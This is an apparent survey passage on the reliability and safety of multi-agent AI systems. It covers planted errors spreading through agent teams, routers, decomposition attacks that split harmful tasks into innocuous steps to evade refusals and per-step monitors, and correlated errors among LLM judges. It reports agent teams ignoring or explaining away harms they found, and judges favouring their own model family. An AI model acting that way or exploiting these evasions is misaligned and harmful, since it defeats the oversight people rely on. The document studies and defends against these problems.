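The researchers define the figure as the extra computation that coordination failures cause, which they estimated from the text that agents produced while working. They separately define a failure ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the same paper imply slightly lower ratios, 1.18 for separate agents and close to 1 for every other design.

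The 17-fold figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of work, because separate agents took only 58% more turns than a single agent. It also had no significant effect on success in the researchers' regression once they accounted for other measures of coordination. The paper makes the misreading more likely by describing the number elsewhere as errors that spread unchecked to the final output.

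The design with separate agents never compared their answers, so its poor results are not evidence against voting. When a coordinator reviewed the answers, agents left out previously established facts in 8% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. Coordination also caused new failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these failures was 1.8% with a coordinator alone and 12.4% when agents also talked to each other.

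### How a planted error spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a single mistake spreads through teams of agents built with six popular software frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on the notice.

How the error spread depended on how the agents were connected. In chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error advanced one agent at a time. In star-shaped teams, it reached nearly every agent as soon as the central agent adopted it. In teams where all the agents communicate with one another, it spread within three rounds of messages. The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including some that had agents assigned to review the work.

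Where the error started mattered just as much. In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached 100% of the team. One planted in an outer agent reached 10% to 16%, because it could spread only if the central agent adopted it first. The insurer's combining step is similarly central, but its errors go directly into the letter.

Xie and colleagues fitted a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. If each exposure persuades an agent with probability β, an agent that hears the claim from n others adopts it with probability

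1 − (1 − β)^n.

In teams where every agent talks to every other, the fitted chance that one exposure to a claim persuades an agent was β = 0.37. Three exposures raise that chance to 75%. The same claim from three agents looks like independent confirmation, though all three may have got it from one source. The fitted chance that an agent later drops the claim was at most 2.5% per round, so these teams hardly ever corrected themselves.

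These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary slip spreads, because models are trained to rely on their instructions. When the researchers inserted the false claim by itself as a message, it almost never corrupted the final result, except in one setting, where it did so 47% of the time. When they presented it as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it corrupted the result 85% to 100% of the time in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth. An error in the insurer's assistant may be closer to the second case, because the specialist that calculates the payment receives "€412" as the official result of the previous step and has no bill to compare it with.

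The paper also argues that errors become harder to correct over time. Corrections in the second round came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and those in the sixth round after 3.9. But this measure would grow over time even if errors stayed easy to correct, because it counts the contaminated work that built up before the correction.

As a defense, Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and returns contradictory ones to the sender. The fastest version kept the error out of the final result in 89% of runs, and the strictest did so in 94% but used nearly three times the computation. Asking agents to review their own messages kept the error out in 32% of runs. When the filter could still check messages but not block them, the success rate fell to 3%, about the same as with no defense.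 The filter benefited from a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a company would have to supply a trustworthy one of its own.

### Who checks the whole

A team can also fail even when no member makes a mistake that spreads. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of agents can behave less safely than the same model working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later looked for the cause and remedies.

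In the main experiment, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test set, which had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only 27 patients with sepsis, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, would cost $1,445 per patient on average. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a compromise.

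The researchers compared one agent with a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The first task was to write a program that detects sepsis. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less for two weaker models. The second task was to write a news recommender that balances page views against misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on another task, would therefore have been a poor guide to how a team would behave.

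Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a psychological term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 points more sepsis cases than a team. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points.

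This explanation is convincing for the sepsis task but not proven. Another Claude model labeled the agents' behavior from their transcripts and had access to each run's outcome. It had to support each label with a quotation, but the outcome may still have influenced which behaviors it labeled. On the news recommender, the same three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

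Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including having agents review one another's work, assigning a separate reviewer to each programmer, and telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat was also unreliable, though it helped somewhat with the two strongest models on the sepsis task. Making one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any part of it, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. This closed the gap on the sepsis task for all the models and nearly closed it on the recommender for all but one. The document alone did not make agents test more, but it seems to have made them more cautious within their own parts.

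All five models were from Anthropic, so teams of other models may behave differently. Every team consisted of copies of one model, so a weaker or differently trained member can't have caused the gap. The same model was less likely to check the whole program when it was responsible for only an eighth of it.

The insurer's assistant has the same weakness by design, because its checker isn't given the bill. Making the checker responsible for the whole claim would mean giving it the bill and letting it send any step back. That would help when a check is missing, but not when the checker makes the same error as the first specialist.

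## Tests of routers, and of harmful requests spread across models

A router has to predict which model will succeed before any of them has answered. Most routers estimate the probability that each model will answer the request correctly, then choose the model with the highest estimate. If cost matters, they subtract a penalty for expensive models.

The simplest routers use the nearest-neighbor method. Their developers first have every model answer thousands of questions and record which answers were right. For a new request, the router finds the most similar recorded questions and picks the model that did best on them. Other routers use a small neural network trained on the same kind of record, or on people's choices between two models' answers.

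A cascade tries a cheap model before a stronger one, so it can use the cheap model's answer to decide whether to call the stronger one. A router doesn't have that information, but a cascade needs a check that recognizes bad answers. Suppose the cheap model is wrong on 10% of requests and the strong one on 2%, and the check rejects 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The cascade then calls the strong model on 12.5% of requests and returns a wrong answer from the cheap model on 2%. If the strong model's errors are independent of the cheap model's, they add 0.25 percentage points, for a total error rate of 2.25%. If the strong model fails only on requests that the cheap one also gets wrong, its errors add 1.6 points, and the total is 3.6%, nearly twice the error rate of the strong model alone.

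### Twenty-one routers with nearly the same accuracy

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five sets of questions. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and the nearest-neighbor method was among the leaders on every set. Even the best real router fell 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points short of the best possible router, depending on the set.

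Lu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to routers learning mostly which models are good overall, and little about which model will be right on a particular question. Hard questions, which they defined as those that at most three models, or at most 30% of a larger pool, answered correctly, made up 9% to 43% of the questions but 53% to 81% of the shortfall. The routers they examined chose models in much the same proportions on hard questions as on all questions. They favored the model with the best overall record, although the right answers to hard questions were spread more evenly across the pool.

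Some pairs of leading routers picked different models on up to 70% of questions, but the two routers in each pair got about the same number of those questions right. Eight routers improved by only 1.24 points on average when they were given ten times as many training questions and a larger model for reading them, which was also retrained for the purpose. They were still 13.3 points below the best-possible router. The nearest-neighbor method matched their average with the extra questions and the larger model but no retraining.

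Some of the shortfall could reflect lucky answers, which raise the best-possible router's score. Lu and colleagues checked this on one set by having the models answer ten times and counting the majority result. The best-possible router's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. This suggests that luck was not the main cause of the shortfall, although the check is incomplete because they compared the best-possible router's new score with the other routers' old ones. The effect of luck can vary between pools. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, found a much smaller effect than in earlier tests when two of the three models each solved 96.1% of a set of mathematics problems.

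Even a shortfall that isn't due to luck may be impossible to remove. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that such a shortfall shows only that some model had the right answer, not that the request contained any sign of which one. But the failure of 21 methods doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. Lu and colleagues suggest letting the router see the beginning of each model's attempt, which would make the router more like a cascade.

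*OrchSLM* (2026) studied routing among seven small models. The routed system's accuracy usually peaked at three or four models, even though the share of questions that at least one model got right kept rising as the pool grew. Each new model added some right answers, but also wrong answers that it gave consistently, which made the right ones harder to identify.

### How much of the gap is the kind of task

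If routers learn only broad patterns, a fixed rule for each kind of task might do almost as well. Lee (2026) tested this in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* with 14 models current in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 98 questions in each of three languages (Korean, English and Hindi), 294 in all. The questions covered seven kinds of task, such as mathematics, coding and extracting data from documents. Lee ran the whole test twice and counted an answer as right only if it was right both times.

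| How the system chooses a model | Right answers out of 294 |
|---|---|
| The best single model for everything | 245 |
| The best model for each language | 248 |
| The best model for each kind of task | 266 |
| The best model for each kind of task in each language | 268 |
| Best-possible router | 274 |

The best possible router would get 29 more questions right than the best single model. A list that assigns one model to each of the seven kinds of task gains 21 of those 29, and taking language into account as well leaves six. It would be hard to show that a learned router had gained those six, because 5.37% of the individual results changed between right and wrong when Lee repeated the test with identical settings. A similar list that also took cost into account got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69.

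Lee probably overstates how well such a list would do on new questions. Lee picked the best model for each kind of task using the same questions that produced the scores. There were only 14 different questions of each kind, each in three languages, so some of the 14 models will lead by luck. All the questions of one kind also came from a single source, so a model's advantage may come from the format of a particular test. Lu and colleagues found that routers fell well short of the best-possible router even within single subjects such as mathematics. Both studies indicate that broad patterns matter, but it is less clear how little room for improvement remains once a system has used them.

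This is good news for the insurer, because an ordinary program can often tell a travel claim from a pet claim by the form the customer filled in. Such a program would avoid most of the misrouting in the two-specialist example, and the insurer could read and test every rule in it.

### Routing for safety

Companies can also route for safety by sending each request to the model that is least likely to give a harmful answer. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested this idea on published results from Stanford's HELM project, in which 44 models responded to requests for 393 harmful behaviors. An answer counted as harmful if either of two judge models rated it harmful.

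How good the router looked depended on what it was compared with. At least one major routing benchmark uses the best single model in the pool, but chooses it based on the test results, which no company can do. Bhatti and Vaddina added a fairer comparison, the model that did best on the training data. They also kept whole categories of harmful request out of the training data, because a safety router has to deal with requests unlike those it was trained on. The table gives the average share of harmful answers on these categories.

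| Models in the pool | Single model chosen with hindsight | Single model chosen in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router never beat the model chosen with hindsight. It did slightly better on average than the model chosen in advance, but the median difference was zero. In 82% to 91% of cases, depending on pool size, it sent every request to the model chosen in advance. Nearly all of its average advantage came from sending every request to a different single model, so little of the gain came from choosing a model for each request.

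The result reversed when the test requests came from the same categories as the training data. The router then beat even the model chosen with hindsight, by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Given one request that drew a harmful response from a model and one that didn't, the router correctly rated the first as riskier 86% of the time, compared with 65% on unfamiliar categories. A test on familiar requests can therefore make a safety router look much more useful than it will be against a new kind of misuse.

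The size of these effects is uncertain. With all 44 models in the pool, the advantage of hindsight was 11.3 points when a harmful rating from either judge was enough, but only 1.2 points with the GPT judge alone. It was also large in only one of the seven safety data sets that Bhatti and Vaddina examined.

If the router ends up choosing one model anyway, a company might use the safest one instead. The safest of the 44 gave harmful answers to 3.3% of the requests, but it refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A customer who asks whether the policy covers a drug overdose abroad might get no answer. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation, among 21 models, between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, so a high refusal rate is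 poor evidence of safety.

Cascades did little better than routers. Bhatti and Vaddina tested 96 cascades, and 16 produced less harm than single models, or mixtures of them, at the same planned cost, by at most 0.47 points. Thirteen of the 16 were also as useful. In 12 of those 13, the saving came from the cheap model being good enough, and passing requests to a stronger model contributed little.

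Some dangers appear only after the router has chosen a model. An agent may open a document that contains malicious instructions, which a router that has read only the customer's request can't take into account. In tests of such attacks, a perfect router would have lowered their success rate by at most two percentage points, largely because one model already resisted nearly all of them. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend using ordinary software to limit what the agent can do, whatever the model decides, but they did not test this.

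### Where routers send harmful requests

Most routers are designed to keep costs low and answers good, without harmful requests in mind. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested three open-source routers that had learned from people's preferences between answers to choose between a strong model and a weak one. The routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% of harmful prompts to the strong model, whereas choosing at random would have sent half. Of two commercial routers from Amazon, one sent 69% of harmful prompts to the stronger of two Meta models, and the other sent 10% to the stronger of two Anthropic models.

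The choice of model greatly affected safety. The weak model, Mistral 7B, complied with every harmful prompt, while the strong one, GPT-4o, refused all those in plain wording. A product that used the worst of these routers would therefore have complied with about 96% of plain harmful prompts. However, GPT-4o complied with 60% of the prompts in the hardest condition.

The test used only 50 harmful requests, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current products. The findings about the routers may stay relevant for longer. Kassem and colleagues found that the same three routers sent 92% to 100% of very simple coding and arithmetic questions to the strong model, which suggests that they routed requests by subject rather than difficulty. Training a router on preferences between answers does not specifically teach it to send harmful prompts to a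 careful model.

Users can also manipulate some routers into choosing the wrong model. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter that detected over 99% of known attempts and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary requests.

### Whether small specialists refuse

Sending a harmful request to a small specialist does no damage if the specialist refuses it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven models 253 harmful tasks, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records, in a simulated workplace. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding specialist that uses only 3.3 billion of its parameters at a time, refused 23.8% of them. The other six models refused 88% to 96%. Two of those six, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are among the cheaper commercial models, so a low-priced model can still refuse most harmful tasks. The result for one coding model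 can't show whether its low refusal rate came from its specialization, its size or its developer's safety training.

Small models can also seem safer than they are. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examines why models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmless responses to harmful requests in tests involving Chinese and Hindi. Of 200 such responses, only 40% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Improving such a model's Hindi might therefore make it more dangerous, because some of its harmless responses came from incompetence rather than caution. In a related test, real refusals were the most common harmless response from larger models in every language.

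The same concern applies to small models that check other models' answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) compares small and large versions of safety-checking models from three families. The tests misled the small versions 6 to 7 percentage points more often than the large ones, on average. A company that uses small specialists to save money may be tempted to use a small checker too, and would then have weaker protection in both places.

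Fine-tuning intended to remove refusals can eliminate almost all of them, and *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) reports large drops in six models. That doesn't show how training on hotel bills would affect an insurer's model. The insurer can test this by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after training. It can also screen requests before they reach the router, so that it doesn't depend on its specialist models to refuse.

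### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

The system as a whole can do harm even if every specialist refuses every harmful request it recognizes. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with an example that needs only three capabilities. In this proof, a system is safe if its capabilities do not make any forbidden capability possible, directly or through several steps.

Suppose one of the insurer's agents can look up customers' addresses and travel dates. Call this capability u₁. Another agent can send messages to people outside the company, which is u₂. The forbidden capability, f, is telling a stranger which homes are empty. Neither agent can do this alone, but together they can:

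{u₁} makes possible only u₁

{u₂} makes possible only u₂

{u₁, u₂} makes possible u₁, u₂ and f

Each agent passes a safety test for f, but the pair fails it. More tests of each agent alone can't reveal the problem, because f requires capabilities from both agents. If every new capability required only one earlier capability, one of the agents could do alone anything the pair could do, and two safe agents would always make a safe pair.

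Spera deliberately made the example as small as possible, and acknowledges that security researchers have studied similar combinations for decades. The proof shows that testing only the parts can't guarantee that the whole system is safe, but it doesn't show that dangerous combinations are common. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools contained a step that needed more than one capability at once. Many of these steps are presumably harmless, such as issuing an itinerary once both the flight and the hotel are booked.

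The remedy is to check the combined capabilities of all the agents. A program can do this quickly by applying the known rules repeatedly until they yield no new capabilities, then looking for any that are forbidden. But someone has to supply the rules, and if nobody at the insurer realizes that address lookups and outside messages can together reveal empty homes, the system will pass the check.

### Harmful tasks divided among models

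People can exploit the same gap deliberately. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. In one test, they tried to obtain working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus nearly always refused and never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B rarely refused but lacked the skill, and succeeded about 3% of the time. Using both models produced the flawed code in 43% of 300 cases, without Claude writing anything harmful. Using stronger models usually raised the success rate. A language model graded the code, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%.

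The benchmark by Kothamasu and colleagues shows that newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, have the same weakness even when one model does all the work. The researchers gave each model the 253 harmful tasks twice, once whole and once as separate steps, each sent without any record of the others. A divided task counted as refused if the model declined any step.

| Result | Whole task | Divided task |
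|---|---|---|
| Refused, six models | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Harm completed, six models | 3% or less | 43–68% |
| Harm completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

Refusals prevented few of the remaining attacks. Errors in execution caused 68% to 97% of the failures on divided tasks. More capable models could therefore complete more of these tasks, although the two newest OpenAI and Anthropic models did worse than the same companies' cheaper models, apparently because they reasoned too much about the steps.

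A stricter filter on each step is unlikely to help much. Three safety-checking models that saw the steps one at a time judged about 97% of them harmless, and people who reviewed a sample nearly always agreed. The researchers had designed each step to be harmless on its own. A filter strict enough to block these steps would also block a lot of ordinary office work.

Compound systems routinely divide tasks, so their specialist models often receive no more of a request than the models in this experiment did. If a customer submits a harmful request whole, the component that divides it may be the only one that receives enough of it to identify its purpose. Relying on the specialists to refuse will then give a company little protection, even if they did well in separate tests, so the system needs to check the request before dividing it.

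### Defenses that follow the whole task

If a harmful request arrives already divided, the defense has to connect the pieces. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that analyzes activity across many conversations. In a simulation with a lot of ordinary traffic, it caught 65.8% of misuse, while a standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. It also caught attacks after fewer harmful steps. It did much better with a tenth as much ordinary traffic, but the paper concludes that it helps but does not solve the problem.

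If one conversation in a hundred were part of an attack, a monitor with these rates would raise about two false alarms for every real one. Someone would have to investigate every alarm, or the system would turn away honest customers.

A monitor can connect only the requests that it has some way to link. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tests some defenses both with a record of all requests and with only the requests they could link. Kothamasu and colleagues raise the same objection to monitors that keep a history for each user, since one person may use several accounts or different companies' models.

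The insurer has an advantage here over the companies that supply its models. It can give every claim a number, attach that number to each step, and have a checker review all the steps together before the system sends a letter or makes a payment. A supplier that hosts only the specialist for reading bills receives the bills but cannot tell what the other specialists will do with the results.

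## Experiments on catching errors by comparing models

An insurer can send each claim to two models, pay it when their answers match, and pass it to a clerk when they differ. The insurer doesn't have to decide which model is right. This check misses an error only if both models give the same wrong answer.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of claims and both wrong on 5%. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the average that Kim and colleagues found on one set of exam questions. They then give the same wrong answer on 3% of all claims, so flagging disagreements catches 70% of the first model's errors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of claims, and flagging disagreements would catch 94% of the first model's errors, assuming the same 60% rate.

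| Out of 1,000 claims | Both wrong on 5% | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| First model wrong, alarm | 70 | 94 |
| First model right, false alarm | 50 | 90 |
| First model wrong, no alarm | 30 | 6 |

The pair of models that fail together also raises fewer false alarms, because the second model is less often wrong when the first is right. A company that chose this pair to save its clerks the work of checking alarms would get five times as many silent failures.

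False alarms are a much bigger problem with specialists than with general models. The travel and pet insurance specialists disagree on about 30% of claims. A clerk would have to read about 43 of those claims to find one error by the home specialist, and might stop reading closely long before that. With the general models in the table, the clerk would have to read fewer than two claims to find an error.

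Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel of nine models from seven companies. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. If models with the same accuracy had voted independently, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time.

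In Kohli's data, the panel's majority vote was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those votes were unanimous. Sending every split vote to a person would therefore have caught 90% of the panel's errors, but a person would have had to review 681 items. Ordinary work should produce fewer split votes, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

Kohli converts the average correlation φ between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes. For k judges, this is

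k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of φ = 0.39 count as only 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. Asking one model repeatedly is worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated verdicts by Qwen3 judges, so nine votes would count as little more than one.

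A second model can also help flag errors without writing its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable each word of the first model's answer is according to a second model. Between a right and a wrong answer to general-knowledge exam questions, this measure identified the wrong one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. It helped most when a model was confidently wrong. OLMo-7B's own uncertainty was no better than guessing, but measuring how improbable its answers were according to Qwen-7B identified the wrong one 90% of the time.

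The advantage was smaller in mathematics, and for some pairs of models answering trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty was a better signal of error. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters. On the exam questions, a second model of similar size from another family was enough, which is encouraging for systems built from small models. Having the second model write its own answer gave a better signal but took 10 to 100 times as much computation.

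### Judges that share the writer's errors

In many systems, a second model judges the first model's answer instead of producing its own. The judge will tend to approve a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges grade the answers of 39 models to exam questions without seeing the answer key. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model, using a version of the formula

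similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

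Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had scored the less accurate model higher.

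Some of the 0.84 correlation is legitimate, because accurate models and a good judge are both often right and so give similar answers. After Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used one model's answers to grade others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

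Later tests support the link between shared errors and lenient judging. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, compared 18 models and counted only joint failures beyond what question difficulty would explain. These excess failures correlated at about 0.5 with judges' tendency to approve wrong answers on a separate set of exam questions, and at about 0.45 on mathematics problems. Giving less weight to judges that shared errors with the model under review, or with other judges, made the panel 3.5 points more accurate than a majority vote.

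In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as judges favor answers from their own model family. No judge saw its own answers. Because a strong family's answers may be better, they compared how judges from inside and outside each family treated that family's answers. Judges from the same family gave it 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did, even after accounting for people's opinions of the answers. The order of the answers was a larger problem, and swapping it changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of cases.

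The evidence that models favor their own answers is more mixed. Arena (2026), which runs a website where people choose between answers from two unnamed models, reports that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten judges gave their own answers significantly higher raw scores and two gave them significantly lower ones, but the apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for other differences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests one reason for such discrepancies. A judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard, so a fair test also has to measure how often it chooses a similar model's wrong answer.

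Hiding the writer's name probably won't stop judge models from favoring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this self-preference in medical answers even after accounting for answer order and how generously each judge scored overall. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%.

A company can check a model's answers with a model from another family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and found that this usually helped more than using a checker from the same family or having a model check itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

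They measured the benefit as the share of approved answers that are right, minus the writer's accuracy. Suppose the insurer's first specialist is right 90% of the time, and a checker approves 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then 97.7% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 7.7 points. If a related checker approves half the wrong answers instead of 20%, the gain falls to 4.5 points. To get this benefit on every claim, the insurer would have to keep asking for new answers until the checker approved one.

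Adding a second judge, a common precaution, mainly helps when one judge is bad. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 comparisons from Arena's site. Human votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of competing models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the human result for 22 of the 23 and made the same mistake on the other, so requiring them to agree gained nothing. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring it to agree with Haiku left eight verdicts, seven of them right, and no verdict on the other 15 pairs. Without human votes, a company could not have told whether agreement meant that both judges were good or that one was filtering out the other's mistakes.

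### Choosing among different answers

When several models answer the same question, the system has to choose among their answers, and the most popular one can be a poor choice. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten models each write ten repairs for each of 525 software bugs. They used various rules to select ten of the 100 candidates for each bug, and counted the bug as fixed if at least one of the ten passed the tests.

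| Candidates tested for each bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Ten from the best single model | 112 |
| The ten most similar to the rest | 25 |
| One from each model | 97 |
| The ten least similar to the rest | 129 |
| Ten chosen to differ from one another | 164 |
| All 100 | 205 |

Consensus did badly because models often wrote similar wrong repairs. But the comparison is harsh on consensus, because ten near-copies of one repair are little better than a single attempt, whether or not it is correct.

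On an easier set of bugs, choosing for diversity in a pool of five small models fixed 129 of the 132 bugs that at least one of them could fix, or more than 95%. But the best of the five could fix 110 alone, so choosing for diversity added 19 of the 22 further fixes that were possible, or 86%. In the harder test shown in the table, it added 52 of a possible 93, or 56%.

Diversity worked because the tests could identify a good repair among the ten. An insurer writing to a customer can't try ten different letters to see which one passes, so it needs another way to select one. A poor selection does more harm when the answers vary more.

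Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, describe this as a threshold. Let M be the average quality of a diverse team's answers, O the average quality of its best answer, and B the quality of the best model working alone. If a selector achieves a share s of the possible improvement from M to O, the diverse team does better only if

s > (B − M) / (O − M).

Suppose the best model scores 80, the team's models average 74, and always picking the team's best answer would score 86. The selector must gain more than half of the 12 points between 74 and 86 to beat the best model. With a worse selector, the company should use the best model alone.

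The researchers tested this on 42 tasks, including coding, ethics and summarization. They compared each team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. The judges who selected answers had also scored the results, so the researchers repeated the scoring with independent judges.

| Team and method of choosing | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three different strong models, judges select | 81% | 61% |
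| Two strong models and a weaker one, judges select | 93% | 73% |
| Three copies of Claude Opus, judges select | 51% | 50% |
| Three different strong models, the models vote | 50% | 51% |
| Three different strong models, another model merges the answers | 18% | 31% |

The method of selection mattered more than the mix of models, and merging did worst under both sets of judges. Independent scoring reduced the advantage of judge selection by about two-thirds for the strong team, so much of the original result came from judges approving their own choices. The independent figures come from only two judges because the researchers excluded a third that rated nearly every comparison a tie. They hadn't planned the comparison with the weaker model, so its surprisingly good result needs to be repeated. The poor result for merging doesn't apply directly to the insurer's combining step, which joins the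 parts of one answer rather than blending competing drafts.

Letting the models discuss their answers can make the results worse. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) studied groups of models that revised their answers after learning how the others had voted. On a test of common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, while those that began mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time. Using more agents or different models did not fix this.

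Hu points out that a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that blocks only harmful revisions has to identify which original answers were right. The models' own signals were not nearly good enough for this. Discussion can also keep an alarm based on disagreement from going off, so a system should compare the original answers before the models see one another's.

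### Tests, rules and people

A checker can work differently from a language model and still share its errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary model judges with two "decision models", which return only probabilities for a fixed list of verdicts. When the decision model Jev was wrong with high confidence, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Sending a decision model's uncertain cases to an ordinary judge therefore saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Some shared errors may reflect grading conventions that the human raters knew but the instructions left out.

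Checks based on running code have different weaknesses. If a fault affects a share q of inputs, n random tests expose it with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The 200 entry tests usually missed the most common fault in the AI-written anti-missile programs. A 95% chance of catching it would have required about 7,100 tests. Tests can catch wrong results even when the code looks plausible, but someone must supply the correct results for comparison.

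Compilers and proof checkers catch every error within a narrower range. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, rejects any program that breaks the language's formal rules. It accepts a program that follows those rules even if it calculates the wrong payment. A proof checker such as Lean examines every step of a mathematical proof and, apart from bugs in the checker itself, rejects any invalid proof. It doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

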